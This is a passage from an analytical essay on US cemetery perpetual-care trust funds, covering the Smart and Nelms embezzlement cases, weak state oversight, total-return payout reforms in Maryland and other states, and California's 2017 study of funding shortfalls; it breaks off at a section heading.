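Buyers of perpetual care had no such moment of discovery. The crucial evidence about the Michigan trusts came from an accountant whom Smart had hired in September 2005 to update the cemeteries' financial records, which were about six months behind. He became suspicious when Smart told him to charge the cemeteries for Quest's vehicles. He left in February 2006 (DBusiness says he was fired) and took his company laptop to the Tennessee authorities. Its hard drive held a record of the withdrawals.

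### What Michigan's regulator knew

Investigators from Tennessee passed this information to Michigan in March 2006, about 18 months after most of the money had left the trusts. But a banker had warned Michigan's cemetery audit manager when the withdrawals began, writing that Smart was trying to liquidate the trust funds and send the money to his personal brokerage account in New York. DBusiness dates the warning to September 2006, which must be a mistake for 2004, since the state was already investigating Smart by then.

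The audit manager passed the note to the commissioner, who replied to the banker, with a copy to Smart, that the law forbade moving the trust money out of state and that Smith Barney could hold it only in accounts bearing the cemeteries' names. Thomas Lynch, a funeral director on a state licensing board, compared the commissioner's response to "that of a librarian dealing with an overdue book". Within days of her reply, Smart had Singer open 14 new accounts, and the trust money went into them and then out again.

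The letter was correct about the law, and it showed Smart how to make the transfers look lawful. If the regulator had asked the bank or a court to freeze the accounts, most of the money might have stayed there. Smart then gave the state more reasons to investigate. Michigan and Tennessee both accused him of missing required deposits, and he failed to file many required financial reports, which is one of the few warning signs a regulator can see without leaving the office.

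Even after March 2006, Smart kept control of the Michigan cemeteries for another nine months. Michigan removed its commissioner in autumn 2006. State agents raided Smart's office that December, and a court put the cemeteries under a conservator, a lawyer named Mark Zausmer. Zausmer found nearly $5 million in New York and saved it days before Smart tried to cash it out. Tennessee seized Forest Hill in January 2007.

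### What the courts ordered and what came back

Smart pleaded guilty in September 2011 to all 39 Michigan felony counts, under an agreement that also settled federal charges. According to the state attorney general's announcement, reprinted as ABC57's *Schuette announces 20-year max sentence, $48 million recovery from cemetery embezzler*, a Detroit judge sentenced him to 4 to 20 years for racketeering, 4 to 10 years for ten counts of embezzlement and 2 to 5 years for 28 counts of failing to put money in trust. The terms ran concurrently with each other and with a five-year federal sentence for tax evasion. GAO, citing Tennessee's attorney general, reports that Smart also agreed to plead guilty to theft there.

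The judge ordered Smart to pay the Michigan trusts $48,670,000, according to the attorney general. A November 2011 blog post, FraudTalk's *Clayton Smart's $70 Million Cemetery Embezzlement Case Wraps Up*, says he was ordered to repay $30 million to Michigan clients and $10 million to Tennessee clients. That may have been a separate order, but the attorney general's figure is official and the better guide to what Michigan was owed.

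The "$48 million recovery" in the announcement's title is misleading, because most of that money was still missing. The state, the conservator and Midwest had recovered about $20 million by then, or 41% of what the judge ordered and 29% of the $70 million that prosecutors said Smart had embezzled. Midwest and the cemetery commissioner could enforce the order as a civil judgment, but Smart was 71 and in prison, and years earlier he had said he had no cash.

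### Robert Nelms in Indiana and Michigan

Robert Nelms did much the same thing in Indiana in the same year. In December 2004, he and his wife paid $27 million for a family-owned cemetery and funeral home business in Indianapolis, which ran several cemeteries around the state. Within days, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Former cemetery owner avoids prison time*, the couple drained $24 million from its trust fund, of which about $13.7 million went to repay a $13.5 million loan. The timing suggests that the loan helped pay for the purchase.

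Prosecutors charged the couple in January 2008, just over three years later. They dropped the charges against Nelms's wife after she agreed to testify against him, and Nelms avoided prison in Indiana.

In Michigan, Nelms pleaded guilty in 2009 to embezzlement and failing to put funeral contract money in trust. He admitted taking about $4.2 million, which the Indianapolis Business Journal describes as perpetual-care money, from Chapel Hill Memorial Gardens in Grand Rapids. This is the clearest figure in either case for stolen perpetual-care money alone.

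Accounts of the Indiana money are vaguer. The newspaper describes the $24 million as money to maintain the graves of people who had prepaid for their funerals, which confuses perpetual-care trusts with prepaid-funeral trusts. Home Equity Theft Cases & Articles (2009), a blog summarising the Michigan attorney general's announcement, gives $24 million as the total for both states and attributes it to sales on which Nelms never made the required deposits. Nelms may well have both drained the trusts and failed to pay into them, which are different offences, though both leave a trust short.

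The cases also had people in common. In 2008, an Indiana grand jury indicted Singer over the Indianapolis money, along with an officer of the bank that held it in trust. Both denied wrongdoing. DBusiness reports that Smart allegedly moved money from his Tennessee cemeteries through the same bank. Two of the largest known thefts of cemetery trusts may therefore be less independent than they look, which is a reason not to assume they are typical.

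### Why a sale is the dangerous moment

In both cases the theft began with a change of control. The Michigan trusts held $61 million when Smart agreed to pay $31 million for the cemeteries, and the Indianapolis trust held nearly as much as Nelms paid for the whole business. A buyer who plans to steal a perpetual-care fund's principal can outbid honest buyers, who would value the fund only for the income it contributes to upkeep. He can then use the trusts to pay the seller, who has little reason to ask where the money came from. Bush's lawyer recalled that the price was high and Smart was willing to pay it.

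The new owner then needs someone to release the money. The trustee is supposed to refuse, but an owner who can choose the trustee or move the assets to a friendly broker can avoid that refusal. Although Smart's 14 accounts had the right names on them, his broker would send money from them wherever he asked.

Next, the thief swaps safe assets for ones that outsiders can't easily value. An auditor can confirm the value of a bank deposit or an insurance policy with one letter, but may have to rely on the fund's administrator or the borrower for the value of a stake in a private fund or a loan to an oil company. Smart told a newspaper that Green's firm was a sound investment, and he defended the Quest loan by saying he had resigned from the company some months before. Such explanations can take an examiner a long time to disprove. Late accounts add to the delay, since nobody can question an investment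 until it appears in a report.

Forest Hill also shows that a fund can lose money through the swap itself. Neither Smart nor his associates received the $9 million lost when he surrendered the insurance policies, so no court could order him to return it from his accounts.

### Smaller thefts by people already in charge

Thefts by long-established operators tend to be smaller, and most of the recent well-documented ones involve preneed money. The Michigan Attorney General's *Former Huron County Funeral Home Director Sentenced for $1 Million Embezzlement Scheme* (2026) reports that Terry Kaufman, a 72-year-old former funeral director from Bad Axe, pleaded no contest to embezzling and converting money that customers had paid for prepaid funerals and funeral insurance. In May 2026 a judge sentenced him to 85 to 240 months in prison and ordered him to repay $1,111,165.77 to 204 victims, an average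 of about $5,400 each.

Customers handed Kaufman their money directly, so he didn't need a change of control, a hedge fund or a helpful broker to take it. Investigators could also list his victims by name and say what he owed each of them, which is impossible for a perpetual-care fund because the loss falls on everyone with a grave in the cemetery and on visitors who may not have been born yet. Kaufman's minimum term is just over seven years and Smart's was four, though Smart was accused of taking about 63 times as much in Michigan alone.

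Some small operators never fund the trust. GAO describes a small cemetery in Oregon that had not put its preneed money in trust as the law required. This was discovered only when a new owner took over, since an honest buyer had a reason to check the accounts. Oregon's fund for people who lose money on preneed contracts paid over $248,000 to more than 160 of the cemetery's customers.

Preneed thefts can also be far larger than any known theft from a perpetual-care fund. National Prearranged Services, a Missouri company that sold prepaid funerals, collapsed in 2008 because it could not pay for the funerals as they came due. In 2010 federal prosecutors indicted officials of the company over losses of $450 million to $600 million in at least 35 states. They alleged that employees had used correction fluid to change the beneficiaries on customers' insurance applications.

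### What regulators could see

GAO's 2011 surveys are the best national evidence of what cemetery regulators did. They describe the states several years after the Smart and Nelms thefts, once regulators had time to respond. But Michigan was one of two states that answered none of the surveys.

GAO's *Survey of State Regulators* found that 14 of 37 states required cemetery inspections, 21 did not, and two gave no answer. Five of the 14 required an inspection at least once a year. Four states gave enough detail to show how heavy their inspectors' workloads were.

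| State | Inspectors | Share of time spent on cemeteries | Equivalent full-time inspectors | Regulated cemeteries | Cemeteries per full-time inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | 1 | 15% | 0.15 | 9 | 60 |
| Texas | 7 | 40% | 2.8 | 244 | 87 |
| Florida | 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 170 | 213 |
| Oregon | 1 | 35% | 0.35 | 454 | 1,297 |

In the ten states that reported both how many inspectors they had and what share of their time went to cemeteries, 38 people did the work of about 11 full-time cemetery inspectors. Arizona required inspections but reported having no inspectors. Oregon law required a visit every two years, but officials there told GAO that they lacked the resources to do many on-site inspections.

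Inspections also did not necessarily cover the trust funds. Oregon's checklist included matters such as whether the cemetery had a map, written rules and proper burial records. GAO did not ask in this survey how often states audited the trusts, so some states with few inspectors may have checked the funds more closely than these figures imply. Tennessee, for example, had to audit cemetery records at least every two years. But the law also required its four auditors to examine all 495 registered preneed sellers every year. That was about 124 sellers per auditor, or one every two working days, in addition to the cemetery audits.

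California has a similar mismatch. Its bureau has had six auditors for more than $3 billion in trust funds. That is over $500 million per auditor, more than twice what all of Michigan's cemetery trusts appear to have held when Smart stole from them. The bureau also forecast its own insolvency.

Regulators knew about the problem. When GAO asked what made enforcement hardest, 14 of 37 regulators chose a lack of money or staff, far more than chose unclear rules or missing regulations. Twelve called this shortage a major challenge, and ten called it a moderate one. But only 12 of the 41 regulators who answered a separate question wanted their state to take a more active role in the industry as a whole. Thirteen did not, and the rest had no opinion.

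Without routine checks, states depend on complaints. Sixteen regulators said that investigating legitimate complaints protected cemetery customers best, far more than chose any other answer. Relying on complaints is reasonable for a misplaced headstone or an undelivered vault, but it works badly for a perpetual-care fund, whose losses can stay hidden for years. Indiana reported one complaint about cemeteries from 2008 to 2010 and no violations since January 2008, the month prosecutors charged Nelms. His thefts were earlier, so Indiana's answer may have been accurate, but a regulator could not have learned of them from those figures.

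States also did little to screen cemetery operators. Twenty of 37 required no licence. Of the 12 that licensed at least some operators, three required a criminal background check.

### Which reforms would have stopped Smart

Between 2003 and 2011, 27 of the 37 states that answered GAO's question changed their cemetery laws or rules. Fourteen added consumer protections, but only one tightened its inspection requirements. Nine regulators thought the changes had strengthened their programmes significantly, nine said moderately, two said slightly and four saw no effect.

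Tennessee responded most directly to the Smart case. In 2007 and 2008 it rewrote its laws to require state approval for the sale of a cemetery, a change of trustee, the wording of preneed contracts, and the transfer of preneed money from a trust into insurance. It also created accounts, funded by a $20 fee on each preneed contract, that help cover the cost of taking over a failing cemetery or seller.

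Approval of sales would not have been enough by itself, since Michigan already required it and approved Smart. Approval only helps if the official checks whether the buyer has the money, as Deutsche Bank did. Checking where the purchase price comes from seems particularly valuable, because officials should refuse a buyer who can't pay without using the trusts' money.

Tennessee's rule requiring approval of a new trustee comes closer to blocking the theft. Smart had to move the Michigan trusts out of their bank before he could spend most of the money, and the rule would give the state a chance to stop such a move. But Michigan's commissioner learned of the transfers as they were happening and asked only for different account names. The insurance rule covers money moving from a trust into insurance, whereas Smart took money out of insurance policies that were already safe.

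Audits every two years would have caught Smart eventually. A theft that starts at a random point between audits continues for a year on average before the next one, and for at most two. Michigan took about 18 months to learn of Smart's thefts without such audits. The main advantage of a routine audit is that it doesn't depend on an accountant walking out with a laptop. To limit the loss as well as discover it, the auditor would need to check the trusts within days of a sale and confirm the balances directly with whoever holds the assets, since the owner's statements may be false.

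After Illinois found that a preneed trust run by the state's funeral directors' association was nearly $40 million short, a 2010 law required preneed sellers to use an independent corporate trustee and required an annual notice to every customer about the state of their money. An independent trustee would help a perpetual-care fund just as much, provided it refused improper withdrawals. The bank in Michigan released the money even though someone there was worried enough to write to the state. The annual notice would help less, because after a few decades many of the people entitled to it would be dead.

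Few states can cover a loss that these rules fail to prevent. Ten of the 40 preneed regulators who answered GAO reported having a consumer protection fund. Nine of them gave figures, and none of their funds had held more than $1.5 million at any time since 2003, about 2% of what Smart was accused of taking in Michigan. These funds protect people who bought preneed plans. Tennessee's accounts do not reimburse customers. Officials there told GAO that determined criminals would find a way around any law.

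## When the income fell: the 2008 crisis, low interest rates and new payout rules

A perpetual-care fund can also stop covering upkeep even if nobody steals from it. After 2008, interest rates fell and stayed low for more than a decade, while cemeteries paid more for wages and fuel. Regions Bank reported in *Why Low Interest Rates Are Hurting Cemetery Owners* (2017) that ten-year Treasury bonds, which are loans to the federal government, paid more than 4% before the recession, under 2% at times in the 2010s, and about 2.5% in May 2017.

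Suppose a fund put $1 million into ten-year bonds at 4% in 2007, and the $40,000 a year it collected exactly covered upkeep at first. When the bonds matured in 2017, new ones at 2.5% paid $25,000 a year. If costs had risen by 3% a year, upkeep now cost about $53,800. The fund had lost no principal, but its coverage ratio, meaning its yearly payable income divided by the yearly cost of upkeep, had fallen from 100% to about 47%.

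### Why the trusts held bonds

State law usually gives trustees wide freedom to choose investments, so long as they act as a prudent person would. In practice, the income-only rule removes much of that freedom, because a cemetery that needs cash will want bonds, whose interest counts as income. Burrus objected to this, projecting that $100,000 with no withdrawals would grow in 20 years to $336,185 if kept mostly in bonds and $756,882 if kept mostly in shares.

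Burrus's second figure assumed a return of more than 10% a year, but large American companies' shares lost about 9% in total over the ten years from the start of 2000, even with dividends included. He was right that the rule distorts investment, but a fund that took his advice that year would have waited a long time for the gains he projected.

Some states also discourage cemeteries from saving income for a bad year. Under the Louisiana Cemetery Board's rules, any income that the trustee hasn't paid to the cemetery within 120 days of the end of the cemetery's tax year becomes principal. This makes the fund larger, but the cemetery can't withdraw that money later, even in a bad year.

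*Cemetery Trust* (Stalter, 2019), an article in the Kansas Bar Journal, describes how the crisis affected Kansas, which in 1901 had passed one of the earliest deposit laws. The state's trusts mostly held bonds and similar investments. Mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of homeowners' mortgage payments, were a favourite. Most cemeteries routinely withdrew all the income, so many trusts held only the legal minimum. Many of these trusts lost value when the housing bubble burst. The Federal Reserve then cut interest rates below 1%, which reduced the income from what was left.

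Plot sales also fell. According to Stalter, families who could no longer afford a $12,000 funeral with a casket and a grave paid $2,000 for a cremation and took the ashes home. The fund's income is supposed to replace sales revenue as sales dwindle, but the recession reduced both at once. Stalter doesn't estimate how many trusts were damaged or how badly, so his account is better evidence of how the damage happened than of its scale.

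In 2010, Kansas officials found that Fairlawn Burial Park in Hutchinson had spent more than $600,000 of its trust assets on operating expenses. The owner went to prison for embezzlement. The timing suggests that the recession contributed, though the cemetery may have been short of money for other reasons. After one reform bill failed, Kansas replaced annual reports with quarterly ones in 2011 and 2012, and required trustees to report separately so that officials could compare the two sets of figures. Quarterly reports should expose similar misuse sooner, but they don't fix the problem of low interest on bonds.

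### Paying out a share of the fund's value

The reform that cemetery companies wanted was the total-return distribution, also called a unitrust. The trustee pays out a fixed percentage of what the fund is worth each year, whether the money came from interest, dividends or growth. The usual formula is

payout = *p* × (V₁ + V₂ + V₃) / 3

where V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the fund's market values at the end of each of the last three years and *p* is a percentage, typically between 3% and 5%. Averaging three years keeps one good or bad year from moving the payout too sharply.

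The table compares the income-only rule with a 4% total-return payout for a $1 million fund that was also worth $1 million at the two previous year-ends. The fund's investments produce 2% a year in interest and dividends and grow by another 4%. The last two columns repeat the comparison with a 30% fall in the market in year two, after which the fund again earns 2% and grows 4%. The trustee makes each payment at the end of the year, and the cemetery adds no new deposits.

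| Year | Income-only, steady market | 4% rule, steady market | Income-only, market fall | 4% rule, market fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | $20,800 | $40,267 | $20,800 | $40,267 |
| 3 | $21,632 | $40,812 | $14,560 | $36,188 |
| 4 | $22,497 | $41,647 | $15,142 | $32,183 |
| 5 | $23,397 | $42,509 | $15,748 | $28,041 |
| 6 | $24,333 | $43,394 | $16,378 | $28,438 |
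| 7 | $25,306 | $44,297 | $17,033 | $28,963 |
| 8 | $26,319 | $45,218 | $17,714 | $29,561 |
| 9 | $27,371 | $46,159 | $18,423 | $30,175 |
| 10 | $28,466 | $47,120 | $19,160 | $30,803 |
| Total paid | $240,122 | $431,423 | $174,959 | $324,620 |
| Fund after year 10 | $1,480,244 | $1,227,362 | $996,318 | $802,349 |

In a steady market, a fund using the 4% rule pays out 80% more over the decade than an income-only fund, and it still grows. But its payout grows by only about 2% a year, while the income-only payout grows by 4%. In year 38 the income-only fund starts to pay more, and by then it's worth twice as much as the other fund.

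A cemetery owner is unlikely to accept half the money for that long, and under the income-only rule would probably want the trustee to swap the shares for bonds. At 4% interest, the bonds would pay $40,000 a year, or $400,000 over the decade, and leave the fund at $1 million. The 4% rule would pay out more and leave a larger fund, which is the best argument for it. If bonds paid 2.5%, the gap in payouts would be far wider.

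The 4% fund compares less well when the market falls. In year two it earns $20,400 in interest and dividends and pays out $40,267, so the trustee has to sell almost $20,000 of investments after prices have dropped. The averaging then spreads the cut over three years, and the payout reaches its low of $28,041 in year five. The fund doesn't get back to $1 million until year 21, compared with year 11 under the income-only rule. A fund that bought Treasury bonds at 4% and held them until they matured would have kept its $1 million and paid out $400,000.

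A 5% payout is riskier. After the same market fall, the fund earns $40,622 in year three and pays out $44,784, so it shrinks again in a year when the market rose. It ends the decade at $717,043 and doesn't regain $1 million until year 42.

A total-return payout shrinks the fund whenever it exceeds the year's income and growth combined. For the payout to keep up with rising costs, *p* can be no higher than the long-run return minus the yearly rise in costs, the same *r* − *g* that determines the size of the original deposit. With a 6% return, a 4% payout is sustainable if costs rise by 2% a year. If costs rise by 3%, the limit is 3%, so a 4% payout is slightly too high and a 5% payout is much too high.

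### The figures Maryland's legislators saw

Maryland's legislature debated the change in 2020 and 2021. Service Corporation International (SCI), which owned about 1,900 funeral homes and cemeteries in the United States and Canada, wanted it. *Total Return Method For Perpetual Care Trusts*, a handout supporting the change, argued that the income-only rule left cemeteries without money for mowing and road repairs, and that local governments had taken over some of them as a result. An investment adviser and an SCI subsidiary supplied the handout's figures, which track a hypothetical $500,000 from 2003 to 2015.

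| | 60% shares, paying 4% | 60% shares, paying 5% | 20% shares, paying income only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid out, 2003–2009 | $188,188 | $228,548 | $222,369 |
| Paid out, 2010–2015 | $187,347 | $213,206 | $149,403 |
| Value at the end of 2008 | $573,815 | $540,391 | $469,632 |
| Value at the end of 2015 | $859,733 | $757,494 | $671,935 |

The income-only portfolio paid more than the 4% rule every year until 2009 and less every year after that. Its payout fell 39%, from $34,224 in 2007 to $20,908 in 2012, which gives a fair idea of how low rates affected a fund full of bonds. Over all 13 years the two paid almost the same total, but the 4% fund ended up worth 28% more. The 5% fund paid more in total than the income-only one and also ended up worth more.

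These figures probably make the new rule look better than it is. The period begins just after a long fall in share prices and ends after a long rise. The payouts are also a percentage of the previous year's value, not of the three-year average. The income-only portfolio's payout rises 47% in 2008, to $50,278, which is hard to explain for a portfolio that pays out only interest and dividends.

The handout also projects the total paid out over 50 years for each dollar invested. At the average returns since 1926, a 5% payout totals $30.55 from the share-heavy portfolio and $13.93 from the bond-heavy one. At the adviser's forecast returns, the share-heavy portfolio pays $10.47, about a third as much, and the bond-heavy one pays $3.72. Both projections assume the same return every year, so neither includes a crash.

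### What the states adopted

Maryland's first attempt failed. LegiScan's *MD HB243* (2020) shows that the House passed its bill in February 2020, but that bill and the Senate's version both died in the Senate Finance Committee. Sponsors reintroduced both the next year. The amended Senate bill passed 45–0 in the Senate and 137–0 in the House, and the governor approved it in May 2021, according to the Maryland General Assembly's record.

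The law, published as the Maryland General Assembly's *Cemeteries*, lets a cemetery draw either all the net income or up to 4% of the three-year average. The trustee must attest every year that the choice should protect the principal, and the state's director of cemetery oversight must approve the switch. The director can later limit or stop the payouts if the fund has performed poorly or the trustee lacks the expertise.

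The law also limits payouts automatically after a large fall in the fund's value. If the value is no more than 80% of its three-year average plus any deposits made since the last year-end, the cemetery gets only net income for the rest of the calendar year. In the example above, if a trustee applied this test at the start of year three, the fund would be worth $694,133 against a threshold of $723,769. The payout that year would be $13,883 instead of $36,188. This would keep $22,305 in the fund, but the cemetery would lose nearly two-thirds of its maintenance money a year after the crash, when plot sales may also be down. The 4% rule would apply again in year four.

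Maryland caps the cemetery's payout at 4%, but more than that can leave the fund. This is because the trustee may not deduct taxes or fees from the payout, and capital gains taxes come out of principal.

Tennessee has a higher cap and is one of the states that first allowed the method in or after 2009. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 119*, which became law in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, allows payouts of up to 5% of the fund's average value over three fiscal year-ends. It also created a way for cemeteries to take back and resell a burial plot with no memorial if 75 years pass without contact with the owner or heirs, the cemetery searches for them, and nobody proves ownership within a year of a public notice. The law requires no second care deposit for a resold plot, so the resale apparently brings in money for the company but none for the fund.

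Other states differ mostly in who has to agree. Arizona lets the trustee convert a fund without going to court. Washington requires 60 days' notice, a written investment and distribution policy, and an amended trust agreement, according to the Washington State Department of Licensing's *Endowment Care Cemetery Election to Use Total Return Distribution* (2025). California caps the payout at 5% and requires the regulator's approval. Under *Section 8726.2* of the California Health and Safety Code (2019), the regulator must first confirm that the trust's investment objectives include growing the principal enough to cover future care.

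Under the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Nature of Total Return Distributions* (2017), a payout counts first as income, then as realised gains, and only then as principal, unless the trust's terms differ. This order helps an examiner see when a fund is spending its deposits, but a payout reduces the fund by the same amount however it is classified.

*Who is using the Total Return Method?*, another handout from the Maryland debate, listed 15 states by 2020, with California due to start in 2021. The Louisiana Cemetery Board's *Report of Trustee and Report of Cemetery Authority* (2025) also gives instructions for trustees who use the method. Adding Louisiana and Maryland brings the total to at least 18, the same number given in Regions' *Business growth strategies for cemeteries*. Louisiana's trustees must report the fund's assets at cost rather than market value, which fits poorly with a payout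 based on market value. A 30% fall in the market would not show up in the reported figures until the trustee sold something.

### Whether owners gain at the expense of the graves

Karen Straughn of the Maryland attorney general's Consumer Protection Division opposed the 2021 bill because it would let a cemetery use up principal. She pointed to recent cases of cemeteries without enough money for maintenance, and doubted that the state's oversight office had the resources or expertise to notice when a cemetery was in trouble. The Funeral Consumers Alliance of Maryland & Environs (2021) warned that owners would take large payouts while markets were high, leaving the fund depleted when markets fell. It also accused SCI, which had $3.4 billion in yearly revenue, of wanting the bill for profit. Zinner said the bill addressed only the present. He asked what had happened to the previous year's estimate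 of what the oversight office would need to review the payouts, which had disappeared.

The counterargument is that preserving principal does no good if the fund can't pay for upkeep. Robert Fells, who ran the industry's trade association, told Regions Bank that a cemetery might have millions in its fund and receive only "this thin little income stream". Visible neglect also makes a cemetery's remaining plots harder to sell. And the income-only rule doesn't protect principal from inflation, so a bond fund that pays out all its interest also favours the present over later decades, though less visibly.

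Who is right depends largely on whether the cemetery still has plots to sell. If it has sold out, the fund may be its only source of money for maintenance, and a higher payout pays for more of it. A company still selling plots has to maintain the grounds anyway to attract buyers. Maryland requires it to spend the payout on care, but the company can then spend less of its sales revenue on care and keep the difference, leaving a smaller fund when sales stop. The Alliance's suspicion about profits is therefore reasonable for an active cemetery. Maryland's law allows the higher payout for both kinds of cemetery, though it could have limited it to those that had nearly sold out.

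### Results so far, and higher rates since 2022

There is little evidence yet of how funds have fared under the new rules. California's rules took effect in January 2021, and the Cemetery and Funeral Bureau's *Sunset Review Report 2024* (2024) says that only one cemetery had applied to convert by 30 June 2023. Meanwhile, the state had increased the minimum deposit after its 2017 study found that most funds fell short. Maryland's director must report by 1 December 2027 on how many cemeteries chose the new method and how their funds performed each year. That report should be the first good test, although interest rates in most of the years it covers will have been much higher than those that prompted the law.

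Ten-year Treasury yields rose from about 1.5% at the start of 2022 to nearly 4% by its end, and mostly stayed near or above 4% through 2025. At 4%, an income-only fund can buy Treasury bonds and pay out as much as Maryland's cap allows without asking a regulator or selling assets. This may be one reason so few Californian cemeteries applied.

Higher rates raise an old fund's income slowly. A trustee who bought ten-year bonds at 1.5% in 2021 can either hold them and collect 1.5% until 2031 or sell them at a loss and reinvest what is left. Rising rates made existing bonds worth less, and the broad American bond market lost about 13% in 2022. Share prices also fell that year, which lowered the three-year averages of funds on the total-return rule.

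Higher rates have also not made up for the inflation since the crisis. A $1 million fund that bought bonds at 4% in 2007 and again in 2023 would receive $40,000 a year both times. Consumer prices rose by about 47% in between, so the 2023 income would pay for about a third less upkeep than the 2007 income.

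## California measures the gap: the 2017 study and the higher deposits that followed

A fund with a low yield can still be sound if upkeep costs little. In 2015 the California legislature ordered the state's regulator to compare yields with upkeep costs and find out whether licensed cemeteries' endowment care funds could pay for future maintenance.

The California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau planned the study with the industry. It held a workshop in November 2015, then formed a focus group that included representatives of 55 cemeteries and the head of their trade association. The group helped the Bureau write a questionnaire and discussed the formulas and assumptions. The study combined the answers with the cemeteries' annual reports and financial statements for 2012 to 2016.

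The 2017 study left out 15 of the 195 cemeteries California licensed. Four had no fund, five were family burial grounds on private estates, and six hadn't filed the annual reports the law requires. The other 180 had paid into a fund for about 8.29 million graves, crypts and niches they had sold.

| | Total | Per space sold |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly upkeep in the long run | $94,007,676 | $11.34 |
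| Fund income in 2016 | $41,320,051 | $4.98 |
| Yearly shortfall | $52,687,625 | $6.35 |
| Market value of the funds, end of 2016 | $1,200,795,074 | $144.83 |
| Extra principal needed | $1,130,635,730 | $136.37 |

The coverage ratio was therefore 44%. To find the extra principal, the Bureau divided the yearly shortfall by 4.66%, the average yield of the funds over the five years:

$52,687,625 / 0.0466 = $1,130,635,730

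Adding that much would have nearly doubled the funds.

### From the shortfall to $526 a sale

The cemeteries expected to sell another 3,998,022 spaces. They can't charge earlier buyers more, so the Bureau divided the missing principal among these future sales and added each share to what the new space would need for its own care.

A new space costs $11.34 a year to maintain, which takes a deposit of $243 at a yield of 4.66%. Spreading the $1.13 billion shortfall for old spaces across future sales adds $283 to each deposit, for a total of $526. At that yield, the deposit would earn $24.52 a year, enough to maintain the new space and make up the shortfall on about two old ones.

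More than half of the deposit would thus go towards graves that other people had bought, a burden on later buyers that Burrus thought unfair. For a standard grave of 26 square feet, the full deposit is $20.24 per square foot, compared with the $4.50 the law required at the time.

Many cemeteries were already paying more than that. The average deposit in 2016 was $329 for a grave, $425 for a crypt and $301 for a niche. The average for a grave was enough to cover a new grave but not to make up the shortfall on old ones. These averages count every cemetery equally, though, and a few very large deposits raise them. One cemetery deposited $3,446 per grave, and the highest deposit for a niche was $16,128. About 40% of cemeteries paid only the minimum, which came to $117 for a grave, less than half of what that grave alone would need.

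### The cemeteries with few plots left

Only 21 of the 180 cemeteries had enough income to maintain the spaces they had already sold. The California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau estimated that another 117 could catch up if their funds grew by about $431 for each future sale. The remaining 42 needed about $2,876 per sale.

Most of the 42 are small and old. Thirty-six cover less than 100 acres, and 34 opened before the state made funds compulsory. Their investments also yielded less, averaging 3.23% a year compared with 5.44% for the group of 117. At the statewide cost of $11.34, one new space requires a deposit of $208 at the higher yield and $351 at the lower one.

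That difference explains little of the $2,876. The main cause is probably that these cemeteries have few plots left over which to spread the missing money. Suppose a cemetery has sold 10,000 spaces, each of them underfunded by the statewide average of $136:

| Plots left to sell | Share of the old shortfall per sale | Total deposit needed per sale |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $273 | $516 |
| 1,000 | $1,364 | $1,607 |
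| 500 | $2,727 | $2,971 |
| 100 | $13,637 | $13,880 |

With 5,000 plots left, the cemetery can fix the problem by raising its prices somewhat, but with 100 left it would have to charge each buyer nearly $14,000 for care alone, which few people would pay. A cemetery therefore needs to correct an inadequate fund while it still has many plots to sell.

### Testing the calculation

The Bureau called its model a general indicator, not an actuarial analysis, which would have needed each cemetery's prices, planned repairs and investment practices, along with projections under several economic scenarios. Its estimate still has a far better basis than the arbitrary deposit percentages, but it has some real weaknesses.

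The calculation's worst problem is that it uses two different yields. The Bureau worked out the shortfall from the $41.3 million that the funds paid out in 2016, which was 3.44% of their market value, but it assumed a yield of 4.66% when it worked out how much principal would close the gap. If the funds could earn 4.66% on everything, the existing $1.20 billion would pay out $56 million a year, and the missing principal would be about $820 million. If they could earn only 3.44%, the missing principal would be about $1.53 billion.

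The study doesn't explain why the two yields are so far apart. Income may have been poor in 2016. Or the 4.66% may be a simple average across cemeteries, like the average deposits, in which case a small fund with a high yield counted as much as a large fund with a low one.

The Bureau also assumed that upkeep per space would eventually cost 80% of what cemeteries spent in 2016, which implies spending of about $117.5 million that year. It reasonably expected some fall, since a cemetery with nothing left to sell needs fewer staff, but it gave no calculation for the 80%. It also noted that owners might drop to the legal minimum standard of maintenance once a cemetery stopped making money, so part of the assumed saving comes from worse care.

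The next table recalculates the gap with a single yield throughout, with and without the fall in costs. All amounts are in 2016 dollars.

| Yield | Missing principal, costs fall 20% | Deposit per future sale, costs fall 20% | Missing principal, no fall in costs | Deposit per future sale, no fall in costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.66% | $0.82 billion | $448 | $1.32 billion | $635 |
| 4% | $1.15 billion | $571 | $1.74 billion | $789 |
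| 3.44% | $1.53 billion | $713 | $2.21 billion | $966 |

At 4%, the most Maryland now lets a cemetery draw under its total-return rule, the gap is almost the same as the Bureau's figure. The published $1.13 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate, even though the Bureau mixed two yields to reach it, but it looks too low if costs don't fall.

Every figure in the table also depends on the funds growing as fast as inflation after paying out the yield. Consumer prices rose about 31% between the end of 2016 and the end of 2024. Even if upkeep costs rose no faster than that, the funds would have had to grow from $1.20 billion to about $1.57 billion, not counting deposits for new graves, to keep the coverage ratio at 44%. If their value and yield had stayed the same, the ratio would have dropped to about 34%, and a cemetery with exactly enough income in 2016 would have been covering roughly three-quarters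 of its upkeep by the end of 2024. Funds that held a lot of shares probably did much better, because share prices rose strongly over the period.

The Bureau's estimate also excludes graves that a cemetery sold before it started its fund, because the study counted only spaces for which a cemetery had made a deposit. The fund will eventually have to pay for the upkeep of those older graves too. The estimate leaves out the six cemeteries that hadn't filed their reports, which are unlikely to be among the best funded. Both omissions suggest that the real gap was larger.

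The effect of the cost per space is harder to judge. The Bureau used $11.34 for every space, whether a grave in a watered lawn or a wall niche for an urn. Niches presumably cost less to maintain, so if they make up a growing share of sales, the estimate for future spaces is too high. Some cemeteries also didn't know how many spaces they had left, so they reported acreage, which the Bureau converted at 1,500 spaces per acre. If they can fit more graves than that into an acre, each grave needs a smaller deposit.

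The study's main text puts the yearly upkeep of future spaces at $41,619,229, but the worksheet in its appendix puts it at $45,337,569. The worksheet's figure is right, because it equals 3,998,022 spaces at $11.34 each and leads to the $973 million of principal given in both places. The lower figure would mean $10.41 per space and about $80 million less principal. It may be left over from an earlier draft.

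California's funds averaged about $6.7 million per cemetery, compared with a little over $1 million in Maryland. At California's yield and cost per space, the Maryland average would maintain about 4,350 graves, or about three acres at 1,500 graves per acre. If maintenance cost half as much, it would cover only about six acres. This rough comparison gives no reason to think California's funds were unusually weak.

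### How plot sales hide the shortfall

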